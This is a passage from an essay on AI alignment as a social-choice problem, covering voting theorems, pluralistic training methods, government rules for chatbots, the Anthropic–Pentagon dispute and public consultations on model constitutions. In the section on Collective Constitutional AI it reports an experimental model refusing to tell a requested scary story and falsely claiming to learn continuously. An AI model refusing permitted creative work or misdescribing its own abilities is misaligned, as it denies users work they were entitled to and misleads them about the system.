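*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that Arrow's theorem has strong implications for AI. No voting rule is uniquely right, so two companies could ask the same people the same questions and end up with different models. Mishra wants companies to publish the rule they use. This is sensible, but it doesn't really depend on the theorem, because the colours example already shows that the choice of rule can decide the answer.

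But the theorem doesn't show that one system can never treat people fairly, and it doesn't apply to the choice between X and Y, because there are only two options. For two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a more encouraging result, which Kenneth May proved in 1952. Majority rule is the only method that works for every set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds when people change their minds. So the 40% who wanted Y lost a fair vote, and their complaint is that a vote was the wrong way to decide.

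Arrow's theorem also assumes that the method uses only rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, so he left out how strongly people feel. Amartya Sen and others later put such information back in and found methods that the theorem doesn't rule out. With these methods, someone has to decide how one person's scores compare with another's, and people have a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong feelings count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a method that removes this incentive by following the preferences of one person chosen at random, but few people would want to set a chatbot's rules that way.

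The circles may be rare in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, for preferences in general, some circle becomes almost certain as developers ask more people, but real opinions are often more ordered. If the answers run from strict to permissive and each person likes an answer less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting never produces a circle.

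### Learning from people who disagree

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts recent research showing that a reward model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. This fault is more basic than anything in Arrow's theorem. It can occur because reward models in practice don't score each answer separately. They use the same few thousand or million internal settings for every answer, and the settings that best fit most comparisons may get a unanimous one backwards. The proofs show that this can happen but don't establish that it happens often.

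In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the average satisfaction a training method delivers in the worst case with the best average any model could achieve. They assumed that each person gives every answer a value from 0 to 1 and usually picks whichever of two answers she values more. Suppose people are fairly consistent, so that someone who values X half a point above Y picks X 92% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average.

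Standard training can do much worse than that, without limit in some settings. Nash learning from human feedback comes as close to the best guarantee as any method can. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, without using the scores. In the ABC example it would give each answer a third of the time, and among the colours it would always pick blue. The guarantees describe worst cases, so ordinary users may lose far less. When 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y, Nash learning gives everyone X, just as heavy standard training does.

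Other methods try to keep the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models, so that if 60% of people prefer X to Y, about 60% of the models do too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each person's preferences as a blend of a few common patterns, then uses a voting rule to choose an answer. Both keep information that is lost in a single score. Developers still have to decide how to use it, and a voting rule leaves some people with an answer they didn't want.

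### Governments that want different chatbots

Governments have begun to write their own values into the rules for AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order restricting federal agencies to language models that follow two principles (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). "Truth-seeking" models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, and "neither do other countries" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

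Some of the order's complaints would find wide support. For example, almost anyone would call it an error that one model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. A historian who thinks systemic racism is necessary to explain American housing would find a model that avoided the idea less truthful, so the two principles could conflict.

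The order is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to AI that the government buys, and it allows partisan judgments that the user asks for or can easily see. Vendors can meet its neutrality principle partly by disclosing their instructions to the model.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), which gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy applied it to its contracts in May 2026 through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon followed in October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the White House guidance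 for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had a harder time with its draft contract clause. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, an industry group that represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others called the clause unworkable because its standards were vague and language models can't be perfectly accurate. The agency issued the clause around the start of October. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work.

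China's rules go further. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers serving the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity. Those values officially include freedom, equality and justice, so an American and a Chinese official could endorse many of the same words.

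The Chinese government and a government that wants AI models to put historical accuracy first could not endorse the same answers. A model that put accuracy first would describe how the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a Chinese provider can't offer that answer to the Chinese public. A company could satisfy both governments by selling a different version in each country, but that would not satisfy a student in Shanghai who wants to know what happened.

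Even separate versions may cause friction. OMB's guidance lets American agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with any other government's rules. That could include changes made for the EU AI Act as well as for China.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In another American dispute, the government and Anthropic disagreed about who should control the limits on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

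The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, covers both rulings. Trump has since said he no longer sees Anthropic as a threat to national security, as 商傳媒 reported in August, but that didn't end the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

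A government and the company that supplies its AI can each claim to be the responsible one. A commander doesn't want a supplier to be able to change how a system behaves during an operation, and an elected government answers to voters in a way that a company doesn't. But someone who fears mass surveillance may be glad that a company can refuse to take part, especially if she didn't vote for that government. No technical improvement would satisfy both of them, because Anthropic's ability to restrict a model gives her some protection and gives the commander a reason not to buy it.

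The government's demands are also in tension. OMB's guidance lets an agency end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a model that breaks the neutrality principles, so the vendor must be able to change the model. OMB exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. A vendor might meet both demands by changing the model only with the buyer's consent.

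### Three kinds of pluralism

If one answer can't suit everyone, a system could give more than one. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, published in 2024. Asked whether assisted dying should be legal, a chatbot could respond in any of these ways:

- **Overton pluralism.** It sets out the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.)
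- **Steerable pluralism.** It answers from whichever point of view it has been asked to take, such as a Catholic or a libertarian one.
- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many conversations it gives each view about as often as people in some population hold it.

Overton pluralism works well for questions that people want to think through. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and the people who wanted "multiple worldviews" with equal weight would draw the line differently from those who wanted expert consensus. The approach also doesn't help when a decision has to be made, since a benefits office can describe four views of a claim but still has to pay or refuse it.

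Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey. It is less attractive to someone who wants help. If a chatbot gives X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time without knowing who is asking, the chance that a user gets the answer she prefers is

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=52\%$$

With a chatbot that always gives X, the figure is 60%. The mixture treats the minority better, but fewer people get what they want.

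Steerable pluralism can do better than either, because the system knows what the user wants. Taken to its limit, this approach gives each person her own chatbot. The usual worry, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* also mentions, is that people will end up in echo chambers. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues therefore proposed "personalisation within bounds". As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise it, people can adapt a model as they like so long as they respect certain community rules or values. A user could choose a warm or blunt manner, but not a model that helps her stalk someone.

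Letting people personalize their chatbots within set bounds would settle much of the disagreement among PRISM's respondents, many of whom wanted their own chatbots to respond in different styles. It would not settle disagreements about guardrails, because those are about where the bounds should be.

### Better data and neutral answers

Personalisation depends on knowing what people want, and the usual method of asking them to choose between a model's answers may hide it. In a 2025 study, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If a model offers two answers with the same outlook, someone with a different outlook cannot show it by choosing between them.

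The researchers therefore had models write deliberately different answers for people to compare, and used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the five countries. Training on varied answers made it easier for a model to learn how people differ. This is progress, because no voting rule can count a preference that people had no chance to express, but it doesn't determine whose preferences should prevail when people disagree.

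Developers could also aim for answers that people on both sides consider fair. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, another 2025 study. More than 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

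A later *Washington Post* test, as described by 商傳媒, suggests that the problem persisted into the summer of 2026. On about 29 sensitive topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always gave only left-leaning arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides 47% of the time, only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, and never only right-leaning arguments. Both companies have since released newer models.

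Westwood and colleagues found, encouragingly, that opponents can agree about which answers are slanted. A developer could use such ratings to check a model for a government buyer, and they would be fairer than one official's opinion. But the ratings measure what Americans perceive, and an answer about gun control that seems balanced in Ohio might seem extreme in Japan. People may also see a slant in an answer that is simply correct. One PRISM user, for example, took accurate answers about COVID vaccines for propaganda. Moving such an answer towards the middle would make it less accurate, though more acceptable to people who saw a slant.

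### A model for each community

Some governments and communities would rather have their own models. Singapore has sponsored SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. The communities can be as small as a Reddit forum. Researchers cited by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale trained models on posts from particular forums, and members of those forums preferred the results.

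How much separate national models help depends on whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them. If two countries are the same size, and 90% of people in one prefer X while 90% in the other prefer Y, a single model suits half of everybody and two national models suit 90%. If each majority is only 60%, two national models suit 60%. Preferences about chatbots seem closer to the second case, since differences within countries in the PRISM answers were sometimes about as large as those between them.

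A national model can also make things worse for a minority. A global company has some reason to please customers of every religion, while a government may want a model that favours one religion. The student in Shanghai already has a national model, and her best protection would be the freedom to use a different one.

### When one person's choice affects another

Separate answers, settings and models let people have different things, which works best when each person's choice mainly affects that person. Sen proved in 1970 that problems arise when people care about each other's choices, and Mishra applies the result to AI. Sen's example involves two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

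Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Suppose each man may decide what he himself reads:

1. Between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody reading it is better.
2. Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd reading it is better.
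3. It follows that Lewd reading it is better than Prude reading it.
4. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

Respecting two people's freedom can lead to a result that both like less than another one. So no rule can always respect the freedom of even two people and also follow unanimous preferences.

Mishra concludes that no AI system trained by democratic methods can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends models for particular groups instead. That goes a little too far. Prude and Lewd's preferences conflict only because each cares what the other reads. A society can also decide that some preferences about other people's lives shouldn't count, and most liberal societies ignore preferences about what other people read.

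A preference about someone else's chatbot is much harder to ignore when that chatbot could cause harm, so giving users separate settings can't resolve the dispute over guardrails. Even a model with good judgment will get requests whose answers would help both researchers and criminals, and the developer has to choose how much risk to impose on people who never used the model.

A community can't solve this with its own model either. A country that sets strict limits on its model gains little from them if people can use a model made elsewhere to get dangerous instructions or write false stories about its elections.

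Separate settings are even less workable for the benefits model. DWP can't let claimants choose how readily the model flags their own claims, since fraudsters would choose the lowest setting. It also can't run one model for people who care most about equal risk and another for people who care most about catching fraud, because the same request affects both groups. The department has to pick one policy for everyone, and some honest claimants will wait an extra day under a rule they would have opposed.

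## Whether a fair procedure can stand in for agreement

A voter whose party loses an election may think the winners are wrong about nearly everything and still accept their right to govern, because the election was fair and there will be another one. This is procedural legitimacy, the standing a decision has because the process behind it was fair, even among people who dislike the result. Some philosophers and AI companies hope that the rules for AI could have the same standing. People would not have to agree about how a chatbot should answer or how readily a benefits model should flag claims, as long as they accepted how those questions were decided.

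People might have good reason to accept the result of a fair procedure and still not be persuaded, or they might be persuaded by a rigged one without good reason. Philosophers mostly argue about what gives people good reason to accept a decision, but only surveys and experiments can establish what people accept in practice.

### Different reasons for the same rule

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known version of this idea, for states rather than machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

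1. People who think carefully and in good faith still end up with different religions and moral views, and nobody can argue all the others out of theirs. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.
2. A government that based its laws on one of these views would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it.
3. But people don't have to agree about how to live. They only need principles for the institutions they share.
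4. They can support the same principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus".

A Catholic may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he values free thought. Rawls contrasted this kind of agreement with a truce that each side will break once it is strong enough.

Rawls reduces what people have to agree on, but he does not show that a procedure can replace agreement altogether, because an overlapping consensus is still a kind of agreement. For AI, even this reduced agreement may be too much to expect, since people who all want a "truthful" chatbot can disagree about whom it should believe.

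### Three ways to choose the rules

The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building AI around it would force it on them. Gabriel favors looking for a fair way to choose principles instead, and considers three.

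One approach is to start from what people already share. Human rights are the obvious candidate, because African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thinkers have all defended them in their own terms. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to things like health care and education would give developers more guidance but have less support. Neither kind of right determines how many honest people a benefits office may check.

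Another procedure is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to be able to control it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

The veil can help the imaginary benefits office, with its two groups of 1,000 claimants, choose between policies. An honest claimant who didn't know her group would have an 11% chance of a needless check under the original model. This would fall to 5% if the office flagged fewer people in group A, and rise to 20% if it flagged more people in group B. She would reject the last policy, which raises her risk and catches no more fraud. The other two are harder to choose between, because the policy that cuts her risk to 5% also cuts the share of fraud caught from 80% to 37%. Rawls thought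 people behind the veil would protect whoever might end up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment and concluded that they would choose the best average outcome. So people behind the veil can still disagree about which policy to choose, even though they can't favour themselves.

The remaining way is to vote, ideally after discussion. Impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem mean that no voting rule will be perfect, but a vote has an advantage over the veil of ignorance because real people have endorsed the result. Gabriel thinks this endorsement can make principles binding in a way they would not otherwise be.

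Someone still has to decide who votes. If every person in the world has a vote, India and China together have more than a third of the votes, whereas if every state has one, Tuvalu counts for as much as India. People can't settle this with another vote, because they would first have to decide who votes in that one, a regress that Gabriel acknowledges. In practice somebody has to start the process without a mandate from everyone, as the founders of most democracies did.

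Gabriel also wants the process to cope with moral errors that most people share. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a fair vote among their citizens might well have kept it. So it would be a mistake to treat any result as final, however fair the vote.

### The claims of people who never use the system

Developers often say that AI should do what its user intends, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, think neither aim is good enough, and argue for fair processes instead. Their reasoning can be put in five steps:

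1. AI systems affect people besides their users, and what these people can reasonably ask of a system may conflict.
2. The usual aims don't say enough about what a system should do when that happens.
3. Whoever runs the system owes everyone it affects a justification. Since these people have different values, the company's own values can't supply it.
4. Principles that come out of a fair process can supply it.
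5. AI should therefore follow such principles, which may vary from one use to another.

On this view, a chatbot may be misaligned even when it does exactly what its user and its maker want. If it helps a landlord frighten a tenant into giving up a legal right, the tenant has a complaint against it even though she has never used it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises work by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who examined three existing methods: crowdsourcing, training on people's choices, and training on written principles. They concluded that none of the three gives a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling could accept this, because their argument is about what a fair process would achieve, and these methods may not be fair enough.

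Giving everyone an equal say may not be fair either. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a reply to Gabriel's 2020 paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a woman and a man both need the last bed in a shelter, and her claim is three times as strong as his. Always giving her the bed would ignore his claim, and tossing a coin would ignore the difference in strength. A weighted lottery would give her a 75% chance and him 25%. The reply recommends some randomness in automated decisions. Randomness could suit an office that has to choose whom to check, since otherwise the same honest people might be checked every time. But someone would have to measure the strength of each claim, and people would disagree about that.

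Gabriel argued in 2022 that AI in important public roles must also protect rights and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. This makes a fair process one requirement among several. That seems right, though it brings back some of the disagreement the process was supposed to settle.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write rules for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A language model compares pairs of answers by these principles, and the developers use its choices to train a reward model, so the people who write the list have a lot of influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the list as much easier for the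 public to understand and debate than thousands of choices by paid workers.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match participants by race because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it. They screened out people who had never come across generative AI.

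The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and the participants cast 38,252 votes and added 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these additions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training could not meet.

The software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

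$$\text{score}=P(\text{agree in group A})\times P(\text{agree in group B})$$

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-scoring statement they kept had a score of 0.723. A statement could reach that score with 85% support in both groups, but not with less than 72% in either.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but the scoring is stricter than that. A statement liked by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have the support of about three-quarters of all voters, but it would score only 0.38 and drop out.

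The scoring gives much less protection to a minority too small to form its own group, though its members may have the most to lose. A religion with 1% of the population would have about ten members in the sample. If all ten were in the smaller group and opposed a statement that everyone else there supported, support in that group would still be 97%. A bigger sample would not help them, because they would still be 1% of it.

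### What changed in the model

The researchers condensed the 95 ideas into 75 principles. About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and tended to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social bias, the model trained on the public's constitution scored better in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also slightly less likely to reflect the opinions of each American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

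Some individual answers show the effect of particular principles:

| Request | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | Denied it and explained the evidence | Declined to give a view |
| Tell a very scary story about death | Refused | Told one |
| Can you learn new things? | Claimed to be continuously learning and improving | Explained that it did not learn from conversations |

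The first answer is an improvement. The refusal probably comes from a principle favouring the "least scary" response, which is a poor guide when someone asks for a horror story. The answer about learning is misleading, probably because a principle favoured responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement", even though the same participants had repeatedly asked for truthfulness. They never saw how their principles would affect a model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future.

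These were experimental models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### Where the disagreements went

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the typical statement, opinion was about as lopsided as in a vote of 87 to 13. They suggest that public participation could therefore transcend partisan divides. But many of the winning statements were hardly controversial. One principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the response that is "most acceptable".

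The constitution left out the statements that divided people. One would have required the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't settle which should come first. People will still ask the model about taxes and vaccination, where the two can conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

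A statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion also failed, because too few people agreed with it overall. Two years later President Trump made a similar demand about the models that federal agencies buy. Participants in a public vote and an elected president had reached different conclusions in the same country, and supporters of either conclusion could call it the more democratic one.

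Even a principle that everyone accepts needs interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research in which the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial share of comparisons. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that different models may apply the same principles differently. Courts face the same difficulty with laws, but judges publish their reasons and higher courts can overrule them. When a language model interprets a constitution during training, nobody outside the company sees how it resolves conflicts between principles.

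A developer could address some of this by asking the public directly about the conflicts. For instance, people could choose between two actual answers about compulsory vaccination and explain their choice. The results would show less consensus but be more useful.

### OpenAI asks for rankings

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took roughly this approach. Its Model Spec sets out rules for how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

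OpenAI also had a model rank the answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each looked for changes to the spec that would resolve these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which to adopt.

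The 80% is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote the rules, picked the requests and built the model that applied the rules. It had also trained that model on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. The company admits most of this. It also focused on preferences that many participants shared and left disagreements among participants for later research, so this study too set aside the divisive questions.

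According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision on erotica. OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about political persuasion. A single answer may look harmless to the person judging it, but the company has to consider what happens if someone produces a million of them. But participants had no chance to weigh that danger, and OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them. Some might have changed their minds if it had.

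### Talking before deciding

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys, each asking roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries what they want from AI. Participants answer in their own words and vote on each other's answers. This partly answers the complaint, made by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale among others, that Collective Constitutional AI consulted only Americans. But many countries have only a few participants in each survey, and no company has to follow the results.

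Voting on short statements also gives people little chance to persuade one another. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that a rule needs justification in real discussion with the people it affects, because they can raise objections that someone thinking alone would miss. The 2024 *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments by Google DeepMind researchers on a system they named the Habermas Machine. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part.

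A small group considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose one by a simulated election. The members then criticised the chosen draft, the system wrote revised versions, and the members voted on them.

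Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, by 56% to 44%, and found them clearer and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The successful statements took account of dissenting views while keeping to the majority's position. The researchers got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

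The questions were about British policy, and the answers weren't binding on anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept rules for AI made this way. A group can also agree on a statement because it is vague. The round of criticism is the promising part, because it gave a minority a chance to change the text rather than simply be overruled.

Simulating the whole discussion would cost less than holding it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal for AI systems to anticipate the objections of people they affect, but reports that current simulations don't represent people well enough on contested ethical questions. It also notes that Habermas wanted the actual people to take part. A simulated claimant might help an official notice a problem, but it can't give a real claimant's consent.

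### Whether the losers accept the result

Procedural legitimacy depends most on whether people who don't get what they want still accept the result, and the AI trials provide very little evidence about this. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with individual statements, but they don't report asking people whose ideas had failed whether they accepted the finished constitution.

Older research on courts and governments is mixed. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly were more willing to accept their authority, even when a decision had gone against them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in many experiments that a fair procedure helped people accept a decision, but that whether they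 liked the outcome mattered far more.

If AI is similar, someone who mildly prefers a different style of answer might accept the result of a fair vote, but someone who thinks she is being wronged would probably be much less willing to. The Dutch campaigners who want no AI in welfare decisions think such systems violate people's rights, and they would have little reason to change their minds because a representative sample disagreed. Rawls would not have expected them to, since he held that ordinary majorities should not be able to override basic liberties.

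The organisers of the next trial could test this fairly easily by telling participants which of their preferences had lost, showing some of them the reasons and the vote, and asking all of them a month later whether they still accepted the rules.

### Who can change the rules

The trials have all been advisory, and companies still write the rules for the chatbots that most people use. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, an 84-page document meant mainly for Claude itself. It sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

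Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society". It also asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political and moral questions, much as a judge or civil servant should be. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise says models should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The two documents differ more in method. Anthropic explains its values at length and relies heavily on Claude's judgment. OpenAI ranks instructions so that its own highest rules override those of the businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions override the user's.

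Both approaches could serve people with opposed values reasonably well on most days, but neither gives those people a vote. Anthropic can amend its constitution, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude" (quoted in *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for revising the Spec, informed by public feedback. But OpenAI decides what to do with the feedback, and it says public input is less likely to change the rules near the top of its ranking, which no user can switch off.

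The companies have a fair case for keeping the final say. They are legally and morally responsible for what their models do, unlike a thousand volunteers, who can also miss dangers that specialists know about. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, since circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun.

That is a good argument for keeping the rules flexible, but it doesn't show that only the company should be able to change them. A company also has commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others. It can choose who takes part in a consultation, what to ask and which answers to adopt, and then tell the public that it listened.

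Voters can at least remove the government that runs the British benefits model. An American company with users in Nigeria and Japan has no such electorate, so it has a greater need for a fair procedure but less to base one on.

### Appeal and revision

Defenders of fair procedures can reply that no single consultation has to get everything right. A person who loses a vote has more reason to accept the result if she can challenge how the rule works in her own case and try to change it later. The rights that make a system answerable therefore also give her more reason to accept the result, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes compensation among those rights.

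Appeals can also improve the rules. If hundreds of people complain that a chatbot refuses to write horror stories, its developer will learn that "least scary" was a poor principle, a problem that no vote on the wording had revealed. Developers can check for some failures themselves, using tests like those in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules. These tests can catch a model that breaks a rule, but people have to notice when the rule itself is bad.

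Chatbot makers could go further and let outsiders decide some appeals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board in 2020 that can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts but can only advise it on general policy. The board takes only a tiny fraction of cases, and Meta funds it through a trust. Even so, it has made the company reverse decisions and explain itself in public, which a survey of users could not do.

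A similar board for chatbots could require a company to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a public consultation's recommendation, and to reconsider by a fixed date. It could also reserve places for groups that would be heavily outnumbered in a representative sample. The same people might still lose every time, but the board would at least have a record of it and a reason to review the rule.

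Appeals work best for people who know they have something to appeal. A user can see that a chatbot has refused her request, but a tenant who receives a frightening letter from her landlord may never find out that a chatbot wrote it.
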